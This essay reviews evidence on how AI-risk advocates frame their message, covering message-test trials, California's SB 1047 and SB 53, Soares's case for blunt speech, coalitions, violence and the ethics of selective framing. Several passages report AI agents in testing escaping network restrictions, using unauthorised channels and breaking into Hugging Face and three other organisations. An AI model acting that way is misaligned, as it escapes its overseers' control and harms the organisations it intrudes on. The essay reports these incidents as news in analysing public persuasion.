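People may also be poor judges of what would move them. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a field trial, run with Extinction Rebellion, of more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. When the researchers asked people what kind of climate message would motivate them, they said a gentle, polite one would. On Facebook, urgent messages that told people what to do got more engagement, especially with pictures of climate damage such as floods. Nobody has published a comparable field trial of the six AI themes, so extinction might do better or worse in one.

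Social Change Lab's trial provides stronger evidence because it assigned arguments to participants at random, so a difference in willingness to act is probably due to the argument they read. The organisation also registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, it said it would measure actions such as signing a petition as well as intentions. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. That is encouraging for campaigners, though the total doesn't show which arguments produced the signatures.

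The shares of readers willing to act may be much closer than the index scores, which are 100 for the environmental argument and 14 for the extinction argument. Suppose that the index measures the gain from reading an argument, and that 30% of people would be willing to act without reading anything. If 40% of those who read the environmental argument were willing, it added 10 percentage points. The extinction argument would then have added 1.4 points, so 31.4% of its readers would be willing to act, rather than one-seventh of 40%.

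Social Change Lab also found that anger was more strongly associated with action than other emotions, including fear and anxiety. But what people read was randomly assigned and how angry they became was not, so people already inclined to protest may just get angry more easily. *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media*, an analysis of nearly 25,000 change.org petitions, gives campaigners another reason to be cautious about relying on anger. People liked and reposted outraged posts about petitions more often, which indirectly brought in signatures. Among posts that spread equally far, however, outrage was associated with fewer signatures.

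Both teams have interests in the subject. Trippenbach and colleagues work for Seismic, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that advises on technology policy. Their result supports the strategy that Seismic promotes. Social Change Lab's recent funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, and the argument that did best in its study was about the environment. These interests don't make the results wrong, and Trippenbach and his co-authors take extinction seriously, so they would presumably have liked their strongest claim to work. But a replication by people who aren't campaigning would be useful.

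### Why would extinction do badly?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People avoid thinking about their own deaths and, when reminded of death, tend to defend what they already believe. They underestimate exponential growth, so stories of AI rapidly improving itself feel unrealistic. They also engage more easily with dangers they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

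The researchers acknowledge that they inferred these explanations from other topics and have no direct evidence about AI. The explanation about death also fits poorly with the meta-analysis described earlier, which found that frightening messages are modestly persuasive on average.

Messages with a personal connection have better support. Trippenbach and colleagues looked at Google searches from 2021 to 2025 and found little interest in "AI extinction", apart from a small peak in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. A parent can imagine such a death without any theory of superintelligence.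 But searches measure curiosity, and news coverage drives them, so they can't show how many searchers went on to act.

### Warnings that changed minds

A message that ranks last can still change what people think. In experiments by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI. Some headlines warned of catastrophe, while others described present harms or benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more concerned about it but no less concerned about present harms, which worried people more throughout, according to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*.

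This counters a common complaint from people who work on bias and disinformation, that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms already under way. But a headline takes only a few seconds to read, and years of coverage about extinction could still leave less room in newspapers for other subjects, even if readers stay just as concerned about them.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to raise public awareness of such risks, tested articles and videos about the danger from AI. It asked people to list the most likely causes of human extinction, showed them an article or video, and asked again. Many people added AI to their second list after leaving it off their first. This shows that newcomers can take in the idea within minutes. But people who have just read about AI can guess what answer the researcher hopes for, and without a control group we can't tell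 how much of the change came from guessing.

Extinction messages also shifted views in an experiment with 1,200 Americans that compared appeals to fear and hope, and in a survey at a Harvard event in March 2026. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend, so it was probably more interested in the subject than most people are.

These studies measured what people believed or worried about, while Social Change Lab measured what they were willing to do. The results don't conflict, because a warning can convince readers that AI might cause extinction without making them more willing to act.

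### Agreement without worry

Many people agree with the stronger claim when pollsters ask about it. Days after CAIS published its statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, Rethink Priorities polled Americans about it and estimated that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing was that other problems were more important. Fewer people rejected the idea that AI could cause extinction.

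An advocate who assumes that anyone who disagrees doubts the danger may therefore give the wrong reply. More evidence that AI is dangerous won't satisfy someone who already accepts that but cares more about the cost of housing. In the British poll described earlier, few people named AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction (Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024)).

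*Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies of how 2,147 people in the United States and China view human extinction from any cause. Participants thought society should spend far more on preventing it. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but participants said the chance would have to be about 30% before prevention became the top priority.

People who think the danger is real may not worry much about it. *Effective AI Outreach* quotes an American survey in which 22% thought that extinction caused by AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years. Yet 72% worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. So more than half of those who thought extinction at least moderately likely did not worry a lot about AI.

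Most people already favour regulation as well. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, reported in Global Government Forum that 89% of the 1,928 British adults it polled in late 2025 agreed that companies should not release AI products until they are proven safe, even if this slows things down. *UK Compass*, based on a survey of 2,774 British adults, also found overwhelming support for more active regulation. But agreeing in a poll that products should be safe is easier than giving up an evening to campaign for it. Campaigners already have majority support, but the issue lacks salience.

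It is unclear whether concern about losing control of AI has changed. Trippenbach and colleagues report that it has held steady at around 60% of the public in various polls. Other accounts of Seismic's research say it fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Both claims rely on Seismic's June 2025 survey of five countries, so they probably differ because they compare it with different data. The 67% figure seems to come from another organisation's poll. A pollster who counts everyone who is "somewhat concerned" will report a much larger share than one who counts only the very concerned, so comparing polls with different questions can show a large fall even when concern hasn't changed.

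The claim that concern has held steady is somewhat more credible. Two of the paper's authors work for Seismic, and a collapse in concern would have strengthened their argument that warnings about extinction have failed, but they reported none. Establishing a trend would require asking similar samples the same question several times, including after the events of summer 2026.

### From lost jobs to rogue agents

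In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around restrictions on their network access, communicated through unauthorised channels and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The full extent of the break-in became known between two rounds of message tests by the American research firm Engagious, so the firm could see how audiences responded to a real example.

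Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial up or down as they like or dislike what they hear. The script in the first round cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, to make catastrophe seem credible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

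People who argued against their own interests were especially persuasive in the experiments described earlier, so the conservatives' reaction is a little surprising. They may not have seen the warnings as being against the speakers' interests, since an executive who says that his product could overpower humanity is also saying that it is very powerful.

For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. They had dismissed future catastrophe as fearmongering in the first round, but now found it plausible. Engagious recommends a script that starts with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then covers the Hugging Face attack, then future catastrophes, and ends with specific rules.

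The example probably helped, but we can't tell from the tests whether the order did. Engagious did not report testing a version that opened with Hugging Face, or one that left out jobs and children. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, adding an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction and replacing the complaint that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't think applied to them, with the complaint that AI is dehumanising. Focus groups are small, and participants used the dials to record their approval in the moment but didn't have to do anything about AI afterwards.

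The groups' views on the proposed rules may be more useful to campaigners. The rules included government tests for dangerous AI, compulsory reports of worrying incidents, and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. In the first round, people supported these whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general but accepted particular measures. Advocates may therefore be able to win support for measures against extreme risks without first convincing people of the risks.

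FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) likewise recommends real examples of harm, particularly harm to marginalised communities. It also advises communicators to stress that people design and operate AI at every stage, so that the public sees AI as something society can influence. The institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that its two most effective definitions of AI made people less likely to think of it as sentient or conscious.

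This advice could make it harder to go on to talk about loss of control, because listeners who have learned to see AI as a tool that people operate may struggle to imagine a system that does what nobody asked it to do. The two ideas are consistent, since a system can escape its restrictions without being conscious, and people are still responsible for building it. Engagious's script may avoid part of the problem, because listeners hear about a real AI system that escaped its restrictions before they hear about future catastrophes.

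### Three hundred marchers and 96,000 emails

In February 2026, the campaign group PauseAI and a new organisation called Pull the Plug marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* puts the crowd at about 300 at its peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day. The march was Britain's largest AI protest so far. PauseAI's protest the previous summer drew a few dozen people.

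Many of the marchers came for reasons other than the risk of extinction. PauseAI's chief executive told them that their concerns included labour, democracy, art and human dignity. So the turnout overstates how many Londoners would march over that risk alone.

Local opposition to data centres has mobilised far more people. Seattle's council adopted a moratorium after residents sent more than 96,000 emails, according to Truthout, and over 500 organisations have joined a national coalition against data centres. A petition in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures, several times the number of people at the London march, and ended the project there. In a Gallup poll, 71% of Americans opposed having a data centre in their area, while 53% opposed having a nuclear power plant.

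These figures show what people will do about a building near their homes, but they are poor evidence about which messages move people. Sending an email takes less effort than crossing London on a cold day. The residents also hadn't picked data centres over other AI harms. Many were worried about water, noise and electricity bills, and might have opposed a warehouse or a smelter for the same reasons.

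The data centre campaigners also had a specific decision to influence. A data centre needs zoning approval and often a water permit, so named officials must approve or refuse it. In Witte's terms, such campaigners have efficacy. The London marchers wanted the heads of AI companies to support a pause publicly, but no official was scheduled to grant or refuse that. More people might turn up to protests about extinction risk if they could influence a scheduled official decision.

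The Seattle case shows that a specific local decision can attract thousands of people who would never attend a march about superintelligence. PauseAI's own figures show that the stronger claim can also recruit people, at least when events support it. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a repost of a Guardian report, says that PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face attack. They rose to 681 in the week researcher Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic and warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

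That is nearly 14 times the rate before the attack. The warning came from an insider, which may have mattered as much as its content, and PauseAI held protests in three cities the same week. The total was still small for a federation of groups in 17 countries. A later march in London drew hundreds of people, and the marchers interviewed in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* spoke mainly about extinction. Both message tests that ranked extinction last took place before the Hugging Face attack, so their rankings may be out of date.

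### Do narrow campaigns produce broad rules?

An advocate worried about extinction needs public campaigns to win policies that reduce that risk. Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigners can do this if they plan for it. They point out that a government could respond to suicides involving chatbots by requiring safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Officials could later use the same powers against more extreme dangers.

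Their model is environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security came together in a lasting political agenda. They present this as an analogy and not as a forecast, and they admit that a campaign may stop at something shallow, such as age limits for chatbots. Whether a victory helps depends on which rule the government chooses:

| What people are angry about | A rule that might satisfy them | What it would do about extinction |
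|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that harm children | Age limits and parental controls | Almost nothing |
| Chatbots that harm children | Independent tests before release | Help, if the tests also look for extreme dangers |
| Lost jobs | Money for retraining | Almost nothing |
| Data centres that use scarce water | A different cooling system | Nothing |
| Data centres of any kind | A national limit on construction | Slow AI development, unless companies build abroad |

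Drug regulation is the best precedent for the argument. In the early 1960s, the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. Congress responded in 1962 with a law that required companies to prove that new drugs worked, which went well beyond the danger that had alarmed the public. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the industry since 1959, mainly over prices, and already had a broader bill when the scandal created the pressure to pass one.

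Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 is a more recent example. The death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen large amounts of material about suicide and self-harm online, helped build support for it. The Act covers many kinds of illegal and harmful content, and the regulator can extend its codes without a new law. But it still covers only dangers of the same general type. A test of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm wouldn't show whether the underlying model can break out of a secure network. The law would have to mention tests for that ability, and somebody would have to ask for them.

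Campaigns against data centres might seem to avoid this problem, since companies can't train advanced AI without computing power. Meta proposed a data centre in Zeewolde, a Dutch town of just over 22,000 people, that would have used at least twice as much electricity as the town. The council approved it in December 2021. Campaigners then helped win a national moratorium on the largest data centres, opponents of the project took control of the council, and the Senate blocked the sale of state land that Meta needed. Meta gave up in July 2022. The Netherlands later restricted centres of more than 70 megawatts to two sites.

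This narrow campaign produced a national rule, but the rule concerns where companies may build, so Meta could put its computers in another country. To slow AI development, enough governments would have to impose limits at the same time to leave companies without good alternatives.

A company can fix the problem people complain about and go ahead with the rest of its project, as Google did in Uruguay. It planned a data centre there whose cooling system would have used 2 million gallons of drinking water a day. After campaigners objected, Google made the project smaller and chose a cooling method that didn't use water. This was a real success for residents, but to someone worried about superintelligence it resembles the 1963 test ban, which reduced fallout but let nuclear testing continue underground.

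Social Change Lab draws a different lesson from Ireland, where campaigners had sought a moratorium through parliament. In 2021 the grid operator paused new data centre connections around Dublin because it feared blackouts. The pause lapsed in December 2025, as campaigners had won no political victory that would have kept it in place. By then data centres were using more than a fifth of the country's electricity. A rule that voters have fought for may last longer than one that engineers adopt for their own reasons, although two countries are too few to establish that.

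The message tests alone therefore don't show that an advocate should choose the most popular harm. Suppose the environmental argument brings in about seven times as many active supporters as the extinction argument, as Social Change Lab's index suggests, and every supporter adds equally to the chance of success. The environmental argument would still reduce the danger less if the resulting law removed less than one-seventh as much of it. A rule about cooling water removes none of the danger, however many supporters it attracts.

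Anton Leicht, who criticised the ties between AI safety groups, doubts that advocates could keep such a movement focused on the right laws. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he warns that advocates are "summoning spirits" they cannot control. Trippenbach and colleagues cite him with approval because they also oppose a popular movement devoted narrowly to AI safety. But his warning applies at least as strongly to the broad movement they want. Parents, office workers and farmers have their own reasons to be angry about AI, and they may stop campaigning for audits once they get what they want.

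The rules that Engagious tested offer a partial way around this. A campaign can make weaker claims, about jobs and children, and still demand incident reports and a way to shut AI down. Engagious's focus groups liked that combination. It is less certain that a resident who wrote to her council about the water supply would write to Congress about incident reports.

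## Should advocates say less than they believe?

A campaign that seeks rules to prevent extinction but recruits people over water bills or lost jobs has to decide how much to tell them about its reasons. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares urges everyone who is worried about AI, including people who work in politics, to say plainly which danger worries them most.

He argues, in part, that listeners notice when a demand is too small for the fear behind it. Someone who expected AI to kill everyone would be unlikely to ask only for an annual report, so a legislator who hears both the warning and the request may decide that the speaker doesn't believe the warning or has another aim.

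Soares also thinks a weak message directs attention to the wrong problem. If the researcher spends her ten minutes on terrorists, a legislator who had begun to worry about superintelligence may conclude from her silence that serious people don't share his worry. She will also find it harder to come back a year later and tell him that everyone is likely to die.

Soares suspects that people soften their views because they mistake their own discomfort at saying something strange for evidence that others would react badly. He also suspects that some people try the stronger claim but sound ashamed of it, then blame the claim when it fails. This is plausible, but much of his evidence comes from private conversations. Outsiders can learn more from a California bill and from the praise for his book.

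### What killed SB 1047?

One of SB 1047's drafters thought a milder bill might have avoided the September 2024 veto, while Soares thought politicians had missed the bill's point. Soares cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said it would entrench the biggest technology companies. But neither man had a vote on the bill, and both could have raised the same objections to one that emphasized the risk of extinction.

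The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was also stronger than Soares's summary of it as a requirement for annual safety reports. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut these models down completely, hire an outside auditor every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That term included mass casualties caused by an AI acting with limited human oversight. Soares is right about the emphasis, though, since the bill's opening findings mention weapons of mass destruction but not extinction.

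The governor's reasons fit neither explanation very well. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them. He argued that strict rules would therefore apply to trivial uses of large models but not to smaller models that might be just as dangerous, which could give the public a false sense of security.

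Newsom may have had other reasons for vetoing the bill. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign by the technology industry. *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (Axios, 2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

The lobbying against the bill is awkward for Soares. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked him in the comments who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger, since the companies that had lobbied against it surely would not have. Soares replied that he had no firm view on whether a bolder bill was more likely to pass. He recalled telling the drafters that it would be less likely to pass but would improve the public debate and do more good if it became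 law, though he admitted that hindsight might have affected his memory.

Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, another AI bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The law firm Wilson Sonsini calls it a "pared-back successor" to SB 1047. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they plan to reduce catastrophic risks, but it does not require annual outside audits or the ability to shut a model down.

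This is the closest to a fair comparison, and it favours the drafter, because the same governor signed a milder bill by the same senator. But the politics had changed by then. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that a working group Newsom announced with his veto had since recommended transparency rules and whistleblower protections.

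Advocates also care about how much a bill would achieve, as well as whether it becomes law. Suppose SB 1047, the stronger bill, would have reduced the risk four times as much as SB 53 does. Then SB 1047 was the better bet if its chance of becoming law was more than a quarter of SB 53's.

### Praise for an alarming book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares wrote with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes its claim at full strength in the title. Soares says the advance praise was much warmer than he expected, and takes this as evidence that people are ready for blunt speech.

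Soares is fairly open about how he and Yudkowsky collected it. They emailed famous strangers such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, and few replied. Most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. He recalls approaching only seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. He and Yudkowsky also did well with people to whom they had a slight personal connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry.

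Five out of seven is a small sample. Even if Soares had picked the seven at random, the share of all such professionals who would praise the book could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 96%. He didn't, and a moderator who featured his post on the forum LessWrong found the argument only moderately convincing for similar reasons. Nobody sent a milder book to a similar group for comparison. Someone can also call a book important without believing the claim in its title.

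Members of Congress had the most power to act but were also the most reluctant to speak publicly. Some praised the book in private, but at the time Soares was writing, none would do so in public. They may have accepted the stronger claim but thought it too risky to repeat.

The praise did impress the friend who had helped draft SB 1047 and had been advising Soares on which endorsements would carry weight in Washington. The friend said it was "slightly breaking" their model of what people there considered respectable, but pointed out that success in 2025 doesn't show that boldness would have worked in 2023. Another commenter, who had helped write a report on AI, mostly in 2023, remembered strong resistance behind the scenes to printing the word "extinction". This commenter thought that by 2025 advocates no longer had to choose between honesty and effectiveness.

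The book became a bestseller when it came out in September 2025. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose company aims to automate work, call it the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom and complain that a book with such a title ought to contain far more evidence. A strong claim attracts readers, but some of them will then expect evidence strong enough to support it.

### Blunt but polite

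Soares uses "courage" to describe what a speaker says, not how she says it. He suggests that an advocate tell a senator he doesn't have to agree, state her belief anyway, offer to explain it, and propose working together where their interests overlap. A speaker passes his test if she names the central problem and says how serious she thinks it is, which she can do without trying to frighten people as much as possible.

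Shlegeris accepted much of this but disliked the advice to present the danger as obvious. Listeners who find it far from obvious may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid, and may not feel free to ask why the speaker believes it. Shlegeris tries to state his concerns plainly while signalling which are contentious. Soares agreed that nobody should fake certainty. He had in mind experts who get so absorbed in whether the risk is 25% or 90% that they forget to tell an official that either figure is outrageous.

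But the difference between 25% and 90% can affect what an honest person recommends. One commenter who leans towards the lower figure worried that some ways of stopping AI would make things worse, so he couldn't honestly say only that it should stop. He compared that demand to the one made by Iranian leftists who wanted to end the Shah's rule and did not foresee what would replace it. To speak plainly, someone in his position has to express doubts about stopping AI as well as fear of it.

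Other commenters wanted to go further than Soares and call the staff of AI companies evil. An AI safety researcher at OpenAI replied that this did not make him want to talk to them. An advocate can say that someone's work is dangerous without also claiming that he is evil, and leaving out that separate claim hides nothing about the danger.

### The case for moderation

Shlegeris (2025) argues in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* that moderation can make an advocate's own thinking more accurate. By moderates he means people who, like him, look for cheap safety measures and try to persuade AI companies to adopt them, while radicals campaign for costly restrictions. The company staff he talks to know a great deal about AI, so they notice when he exaggerates and can say which step of his argument is weak. Radicals mostly address people who know less than they do, and have to spend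 much of their effort getting attention.

Shlegeris doesn't claim that this makes moderates right about strategy. He also thinks working inside an AI company puts a person's judgement at substantial risk.

Yudkowsky replied that moderates believe whatever sounds moderate. He cited forecasts from around 2021 by researchers linked to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. One had a median date of about 2050 for human-level AI, and another had a 5% risk of catastrophe. He said both now look absurd. Another commenter answered that Yudkowsky was criticising moderate beliefs, whereas Shlegeris was defending moderate strategies. Someone can expect a catastrophe and still ask a company for a cheap safeguard. Shlegeris says he can state his views bluntly in private to the people who need to hear them, so his modest demands don't require him to hide what he believes.

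Speakers who hide their views may end up changing them. In 1978, the psychologists Tory Higgins and William Rholes asked students to describe a man to someone who supposedly liked or disliked him. The students slanted their descriptions to suit the reader, and their own opinions of the man later shifted the same way. They had no prior opinion of him, so the effect on a committed advocate may be weaker. But someone who spends years presenting AI as a terrorism problem repeats the message far more often than the students did, which could make the effect stronger.

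Leicht opposes a mass movement for a different reason, which is that the right policies keep changing. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, a model released in 2023, would have had an unworkable demand by 2025, and its members might have seen any new demand as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move on from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can see whether the risk of extinction has fallen.

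Leicht also fears that a movement built by wealthy donors would make genuine public concern look fake. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a bill, partly, he thinks, because opposition to the ban was plainly spontaneous. He would prefer separate groups for narrow causes, such as artists who care about copyright.

Advocates can follow this advice and still be candid, since artists who campaign for copyright can say exactly what they believe. But if donors who fear extinction pay for the artists' campaign without saying why, a journalist who discovers the funding could make the artists look fake too.

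### Coalitions and violence

Advocates of a broad coalition think Leicht's caution will leave AI safety without enough political power. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes John Sherman, who runs an organisation that warns the public about extinction. He thinks campaigners should reach people by "side roads", such as their worries about children and data centres. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that the groups that take part will shape the result.

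A commenter who spent about a year at PauseAI once expected people who joined for other reasons to come to worry about the risk of extinction, just as he thought people who become vegan for the environment usually come to care about animals. But when the organisers of "Artists Against Generative AI", a Facebook group with 80,000 members, shared PauseAI's material, nobody responded. He now thinks PauseAI should put extinction at the front of everything it does. One Facebook group is a poor test of a strategy, but it suggests that people who share an opponent won't necessarily join each other's campaigns.

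PauseAI's American branch can build a coalition without hiding its reasons. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, it welcomes people with any concern about AI as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. Members can give their real reasons for supporting a pause.

The stronger claim also carries a risk of violence that the weaker one may seem to avoid. On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about extinction risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer suggests that such violence may have been foreseeable, because campaigners had raised the alarm before building a coalition that could turn people's fear into political action.

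Someone who believes a company is about to kill everyone may well see violence as self-defence. But one arrest doesn't show how often this happens, and decades of dire warnings about the climate have led to little violence against oil executives. Weaker claims aren't clearly safer. People who worked on AI safety quickly condemned the attack, while many of those who cheered it online were outside the field.

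Campaigners can reduce the danger by choosing their words carefully, without weakening their claims. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged in which he said that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language, and he could have warned that AI might kill everyone without using it.

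### Critics who distrust the messengers

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, although he deeply disagrees with them. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he criticises organisations that survey the public to find messages that will turn it against AI. He cites a large British study, apparently Social Change Lab's trial, and predicts a flood of messages about the topics that did well in it. When he hears an argument against AI, he asks whether the speaker's position is consistent or just whatever will sway the public that week.

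Testing messages is not dishonest in itself. A group with several sincere worries has to mention one of them first, and companies test their advertisements too. Ng's criticism applies to a group that would drop any worry that polled badly. He has an interest in the outcome, since he works in AI and supports a federal law to override state limits on AI development. It is also easy for him to respect sincere doomsayers, because he thinks his side has already beaten their argument.

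Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, distrusts the stronger claim because he thinks talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination. He works for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making. He argues that AI companies delay regulation by pointing to a greater harm in the future, whereas tobacco companies delayed it by casting doubt on the harm they were doing.

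His main evidence is a sequence of events. In March 2023, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them followed it. That September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted. A few months later, by his account, she pushed to weaken much of the European Union's AI Act.

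Kayser-Bril admits that he has no evidence of a secret plan. The survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi also weaken his argument, since warnings of catastrophe did not make people less worried about present harms. SB 1047 is harder to interpret. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, which was about catastrophes, though one might expect them to have welcomed it if fear of catastrophe protected companies from regulation. Kayser-Bril could reply that the companies like the warnings but dislike binding rules.

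### Lying, leaving out and choosing what comes first

These disputes mix the question of what works with the question of what is right. A deceptive message may win votes that an honest one might lose. The researcher in the legislator's office could deceive him in more than one way, or not at all.

| What she does | What she says | What he wrongly believes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | "I don't think AI could kill everyone" | She isn't worried about extinction |
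| Leaves out her main reason | Only that terrorists could use AI | Terrorism is her main worry |
| Starts with a lesser reason | Terrorists first, then superintelligence | Nothing |

The second row shows how someone can mislead with true sentences. The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out in 1975 that listeners expect a cooperative speaker to give them all the relevant information they need. So if the researcher mentions only terrorists, the legislator assumes she has nothing worse to report. The philosopher Jennifer Saul argues that misleading people this way is usually no better than lying.

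Whether a true statement misleads therefore depends on who makes it. Soares calls it cowardly to say that everyone can agree AI-made bioweapons would be bad, but he means this only for speakers who think superintelligence is the pressing danger. A biologist who worries mainly about pandemics could say the same thing in good conscience.

But nobody has to disclose every belief. A legislator who asks how DNA checks work wants an answer to that question. He also knows that lobbyists choose arguments to suit him, so he might not assume the first one he hears is their real reason. A volunteer deserves more openness, because she gives up her evenings for a purpose she thinks she understands.

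The political philosopher John Rawls thought a speaker could honestly argue from premises she doesn't share, as long as she reasons from what she takes to be the listener's beliefs and says openly that she is doing so. The researcher could say, "I have a bigger worry, which I'm happy to explain, but these checks make sense even if I'm wrong about it." This takes a few seconds and lets the listener ask about the bigger worry.

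Some advocates will object that preventing extinction justifies a little deception. The argument would be strong if they could be sure that the danger was real and that deception would reduce it, but people in many movements have felt as certain, and some were wrong. In her 1978 book *Lying*, Sissela Bok proposed asking whether one could defend a deception in public to reasonable people. The test is useful for campaigners because they may well have to make that defense.

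### When motives come out and predictions fail

A hidden motive hurts an advocate if people discover it. In the experiment with the mayoral candidate, the same speech persuaded people less when it suited his audience. Advocates for AI safety have to expect discovery, because they publish their message tests and debate strategy on public websites. Ng found the British study through a blog. According to Leicht, officials in the Trump administration already watch which donors pay for AI safety work and readily dismiss groups linked to the largest of them.

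Stronger claims have a different drawback, since people remember warnings that prove wrong. In his 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines that decade killed far fewer, and opponents of environmental regulation have cited the book ever since.

Research suggests that false alarms do damage, but how much varies a great deal. In laboratory experiments, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz warned people of a threat such as an electric shock and then cancelled it. They tended to react to the next warning with less fear. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

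People seem more forgiving of false hurricane warnings. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) surveyed South Carolina residents who had received orders to evacuate for two storms that came ashore in North Carolina instead. The first false alarm had little effect on whether people evacuated for the second storm. Residents could see on television that the first storm was real and had hit someone else.

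In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a system that sometimes gave false alarms. Slightly reducing the false alarms did not significantly change whether people followed the advice. Giving them the probability of frost made them follow it more often and make better decisions. An advocate who says "one chance in four" may therefore keep more credibility than one who says "this will happen".

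But stating a probability doesn't completely protect an advocate from seeming wrong. If she correctly puts the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10%, there is a 90% chance that it won't happen in that time, and many people will remember only that she warned of it. A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Programmers spent years fixing the "millennium bug" in computers, and when little went wrong on January 1, 2000, some people decided it had been a hoax.

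The claim in Soares's title is safer than Ehrlich's in one respect, because it is conditional. A year without superintelligence doesn't refute the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone. A claim with a date, such as the end of the decade, can fail publicly, and that failure may also harm advocates who never gave a date.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In 2023, some people who feared AI worried that they had raised the alarm too early and would look foolish within a few years. Events in 2026 made that less likely. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and at the end of that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests, according to the Anadolu Agency.

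In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. OpenAI had meanwhile called for mandatory national safety rules, and later that month it paused training its latest models.

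The timing suggests that events persuaded people more than blunt warnings did. Altman and Amodei both signed the statement about extinction in May 2023, and their companies kept building more powerful models. The book had been out for months when Social Change Lab's readers ranked extinction last. Engagious's focus groups took catastrophe more seriously after they heard about a real attack. Soares could still reasonably say that people who had spoken bluntly for years were proved right to do so.

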